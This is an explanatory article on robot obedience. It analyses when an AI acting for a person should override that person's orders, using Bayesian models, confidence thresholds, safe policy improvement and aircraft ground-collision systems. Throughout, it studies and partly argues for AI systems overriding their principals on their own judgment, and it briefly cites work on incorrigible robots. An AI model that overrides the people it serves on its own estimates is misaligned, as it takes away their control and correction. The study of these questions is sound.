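# Between Obedience and Autonomy: When a Robot Should Override, Limit Its Departure or Ask

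## An error-prone person, an order, and a robot that may decline it

In artificial intelligence, robot obedience is the question of when a machine acting for a person should follow that person's order and when it should do something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) introduces the question with two incidents in a self-driving car. In the first, the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in snow, and the car should let her. In the second, a child switches on manual mode by accident, and the car should keep driving itself. A car that treated the two orders alike would get one of them wrong, because although they are mechanically almost the same, they differ in how much they reveal about what the people in the car want.

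Such a machine is usually called a "robot" even if it has no body, so the question applies to a program that books flights as much as to a self-driving car. Looking past the literal order is an old idea. Milli and colleagues cite the "Do What I Mean" software of 1970, which guessed what a programmer meant and corrected errors automatically.

A robot's policy can range from blind obedience to full autonomy. Under blind obedience, the robot always carries out the order. Under full autonomy, it always takes the action that it estimates will best serve what the person wants. That action is often the one the person ordered. When it isn't, the robot overrides the order by taking a different action, or refusing to act, without the person's consent.

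Robots may have other grounds for refusing. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten examples, including an assistant that will not send phishing emails and a nurse robot that leaves one patient waiting for water because another shows signs of cardiac arrest. Those refusals protect somebody other than the person giving the order. Another robot in the paper will not fetch a beer for its owner, who is an alcoholic. That example is closer to what Milli and colleagues formalise, where a robot departs from an order for the sake of the person who gave it.

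### The model

Milli and colleagues describe a person who supervises a robot through a long series of situations. In each one, the person gives an order, and the robot sees it and then takes an action, which may or may not be the one ordered. They call this a supervision POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions in which some important information is hidden. Here, the person's preferences are hidden, but both parties see the situation. Both also want the same outcome, because the robot's reward is defined as the person's reward. The robot therefore has no motive of its own to disobey, and if it acts badly, it does so out of ignorance.

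The reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

The features $\phi$ are properties of the action, such as a flight's price and departure time. The weights $\theta$, called the reward parameters, measure how much the person cares about each feature. The person knows $\theta$. The robot knows the features, but it has only a prior over $\theta$, which is a probability distribution over the weights a person might have, and whatever it can learn from orders.

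If people always ordered the best action there would be little to study. In the model they err, with probabilities that depend on the stakes:

$$P(o=a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{R(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{R(s,a')/\beta}}$$

Here $o$ is the order and $\beta$ is the noise level. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best action, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the orders become random. In between, mistakes that lose little reward are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare. For example, if the rewards of two actions differ by 2 and the noise level is 2, the person orders the worse one 27% of the time. If the rewards differ by 6 instead, that falls to 5%. With a difference of 2 and a noise level of 0.5, it is under 2%. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restates the model with $\beta$ multiplying the reward,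 so a high $\beta$ there means a careful person.

The robot combines its prior with the orders so far to get its posterior, which is its probabilities over what the person wants after taking the evidence into account. Writing $h$ for the history of situations and orders, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid h)\;\propto\;P_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(o_i\mid s_i,\theta)$$

Suppose one of two flights is better for a traveller by 2 units of reward, and her past orders have left the robot 90% sure that it is the later one. Now she orders the early one. If her noise level, which measures how prone she is to error, is 2, she would give that order 73% of the time if the early flight were better and 27% of the time if it were not. The robot's confidence in the later flight drops from 90% to 77%, so the later flight is still its best guess. With the same history and order but a noise level of 0.5, its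 confidence would drop to 14%, and it would book the early flight. The child in the car is an extreme case, because the child's orders are so noisy that they barely change the robot's beliefs.

Two quantities measure how well a policy does. The obedience rate is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra value to the person, compared with blind obedience. With $o_n$ for the order at step $n$ and $a_n$ for the robot's action,

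$$\mathcal{O}_n=P(a_n=o_n)\qquad\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,a_n)-R(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

The advantage can be negative.

In the general version of the model, an action also affects which situation comes next. For most of their analysis, Milli and colleagues instead assume that each situation arises independently of what the robot did before. The robot then has no reason to experiment, because orders arrive whatever it does. A bad action also reduces the reward for only one step, which favors a robot that overrides. The person also cannot object to an override and insist. Slavkovik and colleagues would let people insist in many cases, including those where the only danger is to the person giving the order.

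In the model, the robot's advantage over the person comes entirely from the record of her orders. Her errors partly cancel over many orders, so her history can be a better guide to her preferences than her latest order. The robot observes the world no better than she does, and it knows less than she does about her preferences, which are the only thing hidden from it.

Guide dogs disobey for a different reason. They can see an approaching car that the handler cannot. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this case. A leader proposes actions and can tell only which of them reach the goal. A follower can also tell which of the rest are harmful, and it either lets the proposal through or blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, while the follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for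 blocking a harmless one. If a safe route to the goal exists, the pair reaches the goal when both play optimally. If none exists, they can get stuck forever in a situation known in the paper as a safety trap, where the follower blocks one harmful proposal after another.

The follower in that game is certain of the danger and knows what the leader wants. The robot in Milli and colleagues' work must rely entirely on a guess about what the person wants, so its disobedience is much harder to justify.

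### What holds if the robot's assumptions are right

The first result is that a positive $\Delta$, the robot's advantage over blind obedience, requires an obedience rate below 1. This is close to a tautology. On any step where the robot carries out the order, it earns exactly the reward that blind obedience would have earned, so any advantage has to come from the other steps. Milli and colleagues list this as a remark rather than a theorem, but it rules out a robot that always does as its owner orders and also improves on the owner's judgment, which a buyer might reasonably want.

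Disobedience alone guarantees nothing, of course, since a robot could override at random. The best policy turns out to be a simple one. The robot averages $\theta$ over its posterior and takes the action that scores highest under the averaged weights:

$$a_n=\arg\max_a\;\phi(s_n,a)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid h]$$

Because reward is linear in $\theta$, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. The formula therefore selects the action with the highest expected reward given everything the robot has seen. The order is one of the available actions, so the selected action's expected reward is at least as high as the order's. Therefore $\Delta_n\ge 0$ at every step, and it stays at zero throughout only if the robot's best choice always matches the order.

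That guarantee holds only in expectation, averaged over all the people the robot might be serving, weighted by its prior, and over all the errors they might make. A traveller with unusual tastes can do worse than she would with a blindly obedient robot, especially early on, while the robot still treats her as more typical than she is. Even in the flight example, where every assumption is correct, the robot that overrides at 77% confidence is wrong nearly one time in four.

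If the robot's estimate of $\theta$ converges on the truth after many orders, the chance that it is acting on a wrong estimate shrinks towards zero. Because the model bounds the reward, the loss from such cases shrinks too. In the limit, the robot takes whatever action a flawless person would have ordered. Its advantage approaches the largest amount possible, which is the gap between the reward of the best action and the reward of the person's own orders. Its obedience rate approaches the probability that an order is optimal, since it obeys only optimal orders. This is hardly obedience in the ordinary sense, because the robot no longer learns anything from the order.

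The result covers any method of estimation that converges, including methods that need much less computation than the full posterior. Milli and colleagues require the estimate to equal $\theta$ exactly with probability approaching 1, which an estimate of continuous weights never achieves. The conclusion still seems to hold, because a very close estimate picks the wrong action only when two actions are almost tied. Such near-ties are rare, and the wrong choice then does little harm.

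The remaining theorem is that blind obedience is the optimal policy if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell states it in terms of teleoperation, in which the robot executes whatever its operator commands.

Suppose the person never errs. Each order then eliminates every $\theta$ under which some other action would have been better. The ordered action is therefore best under every $\theta$ that remains, so it is also best on average, and the robot obeys. Now suppose instead that the optimal robot always obeys. Its advantage is then zero at every step. But with enough orders, its advantage must approach the largest amount possible, provided its prior did not exclude the true $\theta$. That largest amount must therefore be zero, so the person's orders left no room for improvement.

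Someone who errs once in a thousand orders already fails the condition. But the theorem doesn't establish how much that matters, and the effect can be very small. In the earlier choice between two actions 2 units apart, a robot that knew $\theta$ perfectly would gain, per step, the gap times the person's error rate, which is about 0.54 at a noise level of 2 and about 0.04 at a noise level of 0.5. Many people would give up 0.04 per step for a robot that always obeys.

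### How fast the advantage arrives

Milli and colleagues ran simulations to see how these quantities develop. At the start of each run, they drew a person's weights on 10 features from a standard normal distribution. At every step, the robot had 10 possible actions, whose features came from the same kind of distribution, and the person gave orders at a noise level of $\beta=2$. On average, a random action is worth 0 and the best of the ten about 4.7, so a person with this noise level makes plenty of mistakes but is far from random.

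The robot in these runs used maximum likelihood rather than the posterior average. It adopted the weights that made the orders so far most probable, with no prior. Its advantage was positive and rose towards the maximum, while its obedience rate fell towards the proportion of orders that were optimal. Hadfield-Menell plots the same pattern over 100 steps, with the obedience rate starting at 1.

They then varied the noise level. The robot's eventual advantage was larger with noisier people, because they leave more reward uncollected. The advantage also took longer to arrive, because each order from a noisy person is weaker evidence about $\theta$, and early on the robot may gain less from a noisy person than from a careful one. A person who orders at random leaves the most reward uncollected, but the robot learns nothing from her orders, and with a prior centred on zero, as in these simulations,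 it never gains anything.

The people who would gain most from overrides are also the ones the robot should stay unsure about for longest, which makes it awkward to use autonomy where it would help most.

### Policies in between

All these results assume that the robot has the right list of features and the right model of how the person errs. Under those assumptions, as Hadfield-Menell observes, it is no surprise that the robot does better by occasionally correcting the person. If the assumptions are wrong, correcting the person can do more harm than good. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) extends the supervision POMDP to robots whose reward function differs from the person's. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does.) Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the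 side of obedience for now, but leave open how far and by what rule.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) divides the range between obedience and autonomy into six levels, from a factory arm that repeats fixed motions to a system that manages a farm without oversight. Mirsky writes that a robot that detects a conflict between an order and its standing purpose can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

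Three kinds of policy, which a designer can combine, limit the robot while keeping some of the benefit of autonomy. Under a confidence threshold, the robot overrides an order only if the probability that the override is better reaches a set level. A deviation limit caps how far or how often the robot may depart from orders, or how much loss it may cause by doing so. A related rule permits only departures that someone can later undo. Under the third policy, the clarifying question, the robot asks the person for information or consent before it follows the order or departs from it.

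One stripped-down decision is enough to compare them. The person orders A. The robot thinks that another action, B, is better for her with probability $p$. If it overrides and B is indeed better, she gains $g$ relative to what A would have given her. If it overrides and A was better, she loses $l$. Obeying scores zero, because blind obedience is the baseline. By the robot's own reckoning, then, the autonomy advantage of overriding is

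$$\Delta = p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

For the traveller, A is the early flight and B the later one, $p$ is 0.77, and $g$ and $l$ are both 2. Overriding has an expected gain of about 1.1, so a fully autonomous robot would book the later flight. But if the later flight might make her miss a wedding, $l$ could be 20 with $g$ still at 2. With $p$ unchanged, overriding would then have an expected loss of about 3.1.

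The stakes $g$ and $l$ may be publicly known, such as the price of a ticket, but the probability $p$ comes from the robot's posterior. The traveller's actual outcome depends on how often the later flight is better when the robot puts that probability at 77%, and this frequency may not be 77%.

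## Overriding only when confidence is high: the threshold and its price

The expected value of an override, $p\,g-(1-p)\,l$, is positive when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

so the right-hand side is the confidence at which overriding starts to pay. If a right override gains 10 and a wrong one loses 90, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio of the stakes matters, and with equal stakes the threshold is 0.5. The traveller's robot, at 77%, clears that threshold, but not the one of 0.91 that applies when the later flight might make her miss a wedding.

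With two actions to compare, a threshold of $l/(g+l)$ gives the same policy as full autonomy, so it doesn't restrain the robot. A designer restrains the robot only by requiring more confidence than that, for instance 90% when the stakes are equal. The extra margin protects against the robot being wrong about $p$.

The threshold alone doesn't show how much of it is margin. Someone who thinks a wrong override does $t/(1-t)$ times as much harm as a right one does good would set the threshold at $t$ with no margin. For a threshold of 0.95, that ratio is 19. Someone who thinks the harm and the good are equal but still sets the threshold at 0.95 has added a very large margin.

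A single fixed threshold for every order therefore makes little sense unless the stakes are always alike. A robot that overrides whenever it is at least 95% sure will override at 96% even when a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as success would do good, and it will obey at 90% even when a mistake would do almost no harm. A designer who wants a margin can instead multiply the loss by $k$ before computing the threshold, which gives $kl/(g+kl)$. With $k=9$, an equal gain and loss require 90% confidence, while a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 require 98.8%.

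The threshold should apply to the probability that one particular replacement beats the order, not the probability that some better action exists. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose two features are $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Whatever the weights, the middle action scores 0 and the outer two score equal and opposite amounts, so one of the outer actions beats the middle one unless all three tie. If the person orders the middle action, the robot is practically certain that a better one is available. But it may have little idea which of the two is better, and then neither is a good bet, because the wrong one is worse than the order.

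### Earlier versions of the rule

The same reasoning appears in pattern recognition as Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, before the literature on robot obedience. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, accepts its most probable label if the probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the item and leaves it for someone else. If a wrong label incurs a loss of $e$ and a rejection incurs a loss of $c$, the best threshold is $1-c/e$. This is the override formula, since relative to rejecting the item, a right label gains $c$ and a wrong one loses $e-c$. If the probabilities are exact, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

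*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same idea to software that acts without being asked. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four combinations of the program acting or not and the user wanting the service or not. He then found the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. If $g$ is the utility gained by acting when the user wants the service, and $l$ is the utility lost by acting when she doesn't, that probability is $l/(g+l)$.

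Horvitz expected the threshold to change with circumstances. It rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed and would lose more by not getting help. He also let the program ask the user first, so one threshold separates doing nothing from asking, and a second separates asking from acting. Users could set both thresholds by hand, and Horvitz noted that anyone who does so implicitly assumes some set of utilities.

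### What a margin costs

Suppose that a right override gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, and that over many orders $p$ takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Suppose also that the robot's probabilities are accurate. An override at confidence $p$ is then worth $2p-1$ on average, and a robot with a threshold of $t$, where $t$ is at least 0.5, earns

$$\int_t^1(2p-1)\,dp=t(1-t)$$

per order.

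| Threshold | Orders overridden | Share of overrides that are wrong | Advantage per order | Share of the maximum kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 0.24 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.0475 | 19% |

Raising the confidence threshold for overriding from 0.5 to 0.6 removes a fifth of the overrides but only 4% of the benefit of autonomy, because the removed overrides are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. The loss grows with the square of the margin above 0.5, and the familiar standard of 95% confidence gives up four fifths of the benefit.

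These shares depend heavily on how $p$ is distributed. If its density is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{k-1}$, a threshold of $t$ keeps a share of $[4t(1-t)]^k$. The even spread is $k=1$. With $k=2$, where the robot is mostly unsure, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only 13% of the benefit. With $k=\tfrac12$, where it is mostly close to certain either way, the same threshold keeps 60%.

All of these distributions also describe a rather poor decision-maker, who picks the worse action half the time. If the density of $p$ instead falls linearly to zero at $p=1$, the person picks the worse action a third of the time. A threshold of 0.75 then keeps half of the benefit, and 0.9 keeps about a tenth. When a person's orders are usually good, a robot that requires a big margin before overriding will almost always obey.

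The distribution also changes as the robot learns. In Milli and colleagues' model, $p$ moves towards 0 or 1 as orders accumulate, except where two actions are almost tied and little is at stake. A fixed margin therefore loses the most benefit at the beginning and mainly delays overrides. The delay is longest with error-prone people, who have the most to gain from overrides.

Setting the threshold too low can lose far more than setting it too high. With stakes of 10 and 90 and $p$ spread evenly, the robot gains an average of 0.5 per order at the right threshold of 0.9. At 0.95 it keeps three quarters of that, and at 1 it never overrides and gains nothing. It also gains nothing on average at 0.8, and at 0.5 it loses 7.5 per order, fifteen times the gain at the right threshold. A designer who has only a rough idea of $l$ therefore has good reason to guess high.

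### Whether a Bayesian robot needs a margin

Milli and colleagues' guarantee, that a robot maximising expected reward under its posterior never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, seems to leave no room for a margin. The argument against one has four premises:

1. The robot should do whatever has the highest expected value for the person.
2. Its posterior covers everything it is unsure about, including what she wants, how often she errs and how much is at stake.
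3. The resulting probabilities are right, so that among the occasions when $p$ is 0.8, the override is better on 80%.
4. A margin changes what the robot does only when $p$ lies above $l/(g+l)$ and below the raised threshold.

In every case the fourth premise describes, the override has a positive expected value, so a margin that blocks any of these overrides can only do harm on average.

On this view, a margin counts the same doubt twice. In the flight example, the robot's confidence in the later flight was 77% at a noise level of 2 and 14% at 0.5. If the robot thinks the two noise levels equally likely, its confidence is 60%, so its doubt about the traveller's noise level has already made it more cautious. The same goes for doubt about the stakes, since a loss that is equally likely to be 30 or 150 enters the formula as 90.

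Those who want a margin can accept the first and fourth premises and reject the other two. A posterior spreads probability only over the possibilities in the robot's model. If the model has no feature for, say, how much the traveller dislikes a particular airport, the robot is in effect certain that she doesn't care about it, and no number of orders will change that. It will attribute her orders to other preferences or to error. Milli and colleagues say a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be incorrect, and warn that this can make the robot overconfident.

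Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class rather than a higher threshold everywhere. If a robot is underconfident about some kind of override, the threshold for that kind should be lower.

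Still, there is a reason to expect errors that favor overriding. Suppose that in every case the override is really better 45% of the time, and that the robot's estimate is ten points too high in half the cases and ten points too low in the rest. Its errors average out to zero. But with equal stakes it overrides only when its estimate is 55%, so it overrides exactly where it has overestimated, and with stakes of 1 it loses 0.1 each time. A threshold of 0.6 would prevent all of these losses. (A robot whose model was correct would have allowed for the noise in its estimates and settled on 45% throughout.)

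An example from Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, can be adapted to show how a margin can help. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold, but he values whatever is inside either 4 too high or 3 too low. If Alice leaves the decision to him, she averages 1.92, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she shouldn't. Suppose instead that opening the box is her order, and Bob refuses only if he expects the refusal to gain at least 3. He still refuses when he knows the box holds −5 or 3 and his valuation is too low, which helps Alice on average. He no longer refuses when he knows it holds −5 or 8, because he expects to gain too little, and those refusals would have hurt her on average. Alice's average rises to 2.17, more than she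 gets by always opening the box.

Herrmann and colleagues also use a theorem from earlier work by Dorst and others to state the condition under which a person should hand over every decision to an agent that shares her goals. The condition, called total trust, is that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, she comes to expect at least $t$ herself. For example, if she learns that a robot expects an override to gain her 3, she should then expect a gain of at least 3. A person with total trust in the robot doesn't need to require a margin before it overrides her. Herrmann and colleagues consider total trust rare in practice, but they show that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational without it.

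The obvious Bayesian answer is to enlarge the model, so that the robot gives some probability to its own model being wrong. A designer can do the same calculation from outside. Suppose she thinks there is a chance $q$ that the robot's model is badly wrong, and that in this case its overrides are better only a fraction $r$ of the time, whatever its stated confidence. Her own probability that an override is better is then

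$$p'=(1-q)\,p+q\,r$$

If $q$ and $r$ are both 0.2 and the stakes are equal, $p'$ exceeds 0.5 once the robot's $p$ exceeds 0.575, so $p$ needs to be only slightly above 0.5 to justify overriding. But if the stakes require a threshold of 0.9, the robot should never override, because $p'$ is only 0.84 even when the robot is completely certain.

The argument against a margin holds for a robot that has to rely on its own posterior, but not for a designer who has reasons to distrust that posterior. If she can name what the robot might be missing, it is better to add it to the model, where evidence can raise or lower the doubt. A margin is for doubts she can't specify. Its protection is limited, because a threshold of 0.95 won't stop a robot that is wrongly 99% sure from overriding.

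### Leaving a baseline only where the data suffice

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards how to act, have proved guarantees for a similar problem. An organisation already has a policy that works tolerably, called the baseline. A program proposes changes to it based on recorded data, and the organisation wants to avoid adopting any that make things worse. For a robot that takes orders, the baseline is blind obedience.

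In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum level of performance and an error probability $\delta$. Their algorithm returns either a new policy or no solution, and it returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It uses a fifth of the data to pick a candidate policy. On the remaining data, it estimates the candidate's performance by giving more weight to recorded runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce, and computes a lower bound on that performance. It accepts the candidate only if this bound meets the minimum. It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data could double the chance of accepting a bad one.

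The guarantee requires a lot of data. On a standard control problem called Mountain Car, with the permitted error rate $\delta$ set to 5%, the strictly safe version never changed the policy when it had 50 recorded runs, though it found improvements with 900. Versions that replace the strict bound with a common statistical approximation needed far fewer runs, in some cases only 50. These versions can in principle exceed the permitted error rate, but in these experiments every version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, so all of them were much more cautious than the 5% limit required.

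Repeated use weakens the guarantee, which matters for a robot that decides every day whether to override. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

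Deciding case by case is closer to what a robot does with orders than accepting or rejecting a whole policy is. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each action occurs in each state in the data. Where the count is below a set number, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those that occur often enough.

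They tested this 100,000 times on a small grid in which the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and if the results happened to be good, the program adopted the action. With the count rule, even the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from some with very little data and a low required count.

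How much the rule helped depended on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with a baseline only slightly better than random, ordinary reinforcement learning did better and was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement. With a baseline close to optimal, only the methods that used the count rule were safe. The same presumably holds for orders, so caution would prevent the most improvement when a person's orders are poor and give the most protection when they are good.

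Laroche and colleagues also prove a safety bound for their main algorithm, but it is far too loose to explain these results, so the evidence for safety at low counts is experimental. In the 25-cell grid, with a required count of 20 and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound allows a loss of more than 100, when the best policy scores only 0.6.

Two follow-ups loosen the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no count with a limit on how far the policy may change, which tightens as local uncertainty grows. This version is still provably safe and gives up less performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) deals with data collected under human supervision, where nobody has written the baseline down. It estimates the baseline from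 the data and still proves an improvement over the true baseline, with little loss of performance in experiments.

The cleanest guarantee covers a program that learns as it goes. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. In each round the program picks one of $K+1$ options and observes a noisy reward. Option 0 is the default. Write $\mu_i$ for the average reward of option $i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and $I_s$ for the option chosen in round $s$. If the noise is independent and has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

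$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for all } t\in\{1,\dots,n\}$$

At no time, in other words, has the program's total expected reward fallen below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned.

The algorithm achieves this by building up a surplus. Each round of the default earns slightly more than the constraint requires, and the program tries something else only if the surplus would cover the worst plausible result. With a default worth 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$, each default round adds 0.05. An untried option might be worth nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the program plays the default nine times before its first experiment. Over the long run, the constraint reduces total reward by an amount roughly proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so halving the permitted loss $\alpha$ roughly doubles the reduction. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm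 can do much better in the worst case.

### Rewards the robot never sees

None of these guarantees transfers directly to a robot that takes orders, because each relies on observed rewards. When the company in Wu and colleagues' example tries a new page, it sees the clicks. Averaging more clicks brings the estimate closer to the truth, whatever the program's initial estimate was. The robot sees only that the traveller ordered the early flight. To estimate from that order how much the flight is worth to her, it needs a model of what she might care about and how she makes mistakes. If the model is wrong, more orders can make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

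Even when the model has the correct form, orders don't fully determine the rewards. In Milli and colleagues' model, doubling every reward along with the noise level leaves the probability of every order unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to the reward of every available action. Orders therefore can't establish the absolute size of a loss, which a bound like that of Laroche and colleagues requires, or what 90% of the default's reward would be. The robot has to get the scale and the zero point from another source, such as ticket prices.

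Another problem is that a robot that has always obeyed has no record of overriding. If it treats the situation and the order together as the state, its count for every possible override is zero, and under the rule of Laroche and colleagues it would obey forever. It could instead count the orders it has seen in similar situations and override only where there are plenty. That would guard against conclusions drawn from too few orders, but not against the distortion caused by a missing feature, which does not shrink with more orders.

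If the traveller rated each trip afterwards, the robot would have something like observed rewards. The guarantees could then apply again, but they would cover her ratings, which may differ from what she wants. Herrmann and colleagues sketch such a scheme, in which a person repeatedly chooses between deciding for herself and delegating, sees how each choice turns out, and learns which works better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm settled on the better choice. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the consequences of each error grow more serious, because a person can tolerate fewer errors.

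## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

For more than a decade, machines have overridden pilots close to the ground, where trial and error is most dangerous. The US Air Force began using the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16 fighters in late 2014. Its only purpose is to stop a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

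Some of these pilots are distracted or disoriented, and others are unconscious, because a hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. If control movements count as orders, an unconscious pilot's orders carry about as little information as those of the child who switched the car to manual, so overriding them loses little.

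### How the takeover works

The onboard computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a standard recovery manoeuvre began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. The system does nothing while the path stays clear of the buffer, because there is still time to recover, and takes over once the path enters it. In an F-16, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe course. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system.

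Small propeller aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so their version of the system has three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The computer checks all three and takes over only when the last one that still works is about to stop working.

The threshold formula assumed that a system must override immediately or never. Auto GCAS can wait, which gives it more information, because each second without a pull-up makes it less likely that the pilot is about to perform one. How long it can usefully wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", meaning that it starts at the last moment and uses the full permitted force. Pilots may regard an earlier, gentler intervention as unnecessary, because they could have recovered later themselves.

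In Shapiro's Air Force account, *Point of Recovery*, an instructor describes watching a student black out in a turn of more than 8 g. The student's F-16 fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor called for him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

### Inaction as the default

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority:

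1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or create a danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without the system taking over.
3. Prevent collisions.

Because the system's purpose comes last, the system does nothing unless it can establish both that there is a real danger and that a takeover would make things safer. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an open-source version that switches itself off if it can't verify a sensor's reading of which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

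*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a similar rule for small civilian aircraft. The system would go into standby whenever its position, altitude or airspeed data became too inaccurate for collision avoidance. This rule tests whether the data can support any confidence at all, which is different from requiring more confidence before an override.

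Taken literally, a strict order of priority would forbid every takeover, since any takeover has some chance of doing harm. LeClair and colleagues therefore turn the requirements into rates. They borrow a measure called the risk ratio from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{C_{\text{out of reach}}+C_{\text{failed}}+C_{\text{induced}}}{C_{\text{without}}}$$

The numerator is the number of collisions expected with the system installed: those it was never designed to prevent, those it was designed to prevent but doesn't, and those it causes. The denominator is the number expected without it. A ratio below 1 means the system prevents more collisions than it causes. The ratio measures the autonomy advantage only in collisions, so it leaves out the harm from needless takeovers that don't cause one.

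LeClair and colleagues propose separate limits for nuisance activations and malfunctions. A nuisance activation is an unnecessary takeover by a system that is working as designed. They would allow at most one per 1,000 flight hours in cruise and one per 10 hours of continuous low flying in mountains. For takeovers that result from a malfunction and put a safe aircraft in danger, they would allow at most one per 100,000 hours in cruise and one per 10,000 hours near airports.

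The limits on nuisance are so strict because pilots can turn the system off. Hook, Urban and colleagues, whose evaluation of a small-aircraft version appears below, cite earlier research in which pilots quickly tuned out ground warnings that were often false, or disabled them. A needless pull-up therefore makes it likelier that the system will be off when the pilot needs it, and the loss $l$ has to include that risk. Without it, even a tiny suspicion would justify overriding, because a crash is so much worse than a needless pull-up. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the threshold would be about 0.01%.

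### The record on the F-16

By 2010, testers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, which on its own is good evidence for a failure rate below about 0.2%. Shapiro counts four saves in service by 2016. In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Two undated pages give higher totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and a page from Lockheed Martin, another of the developers, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no accident of the type the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years after installation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*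 reports that the US Navy is due to install the system on two more types of aircraft.

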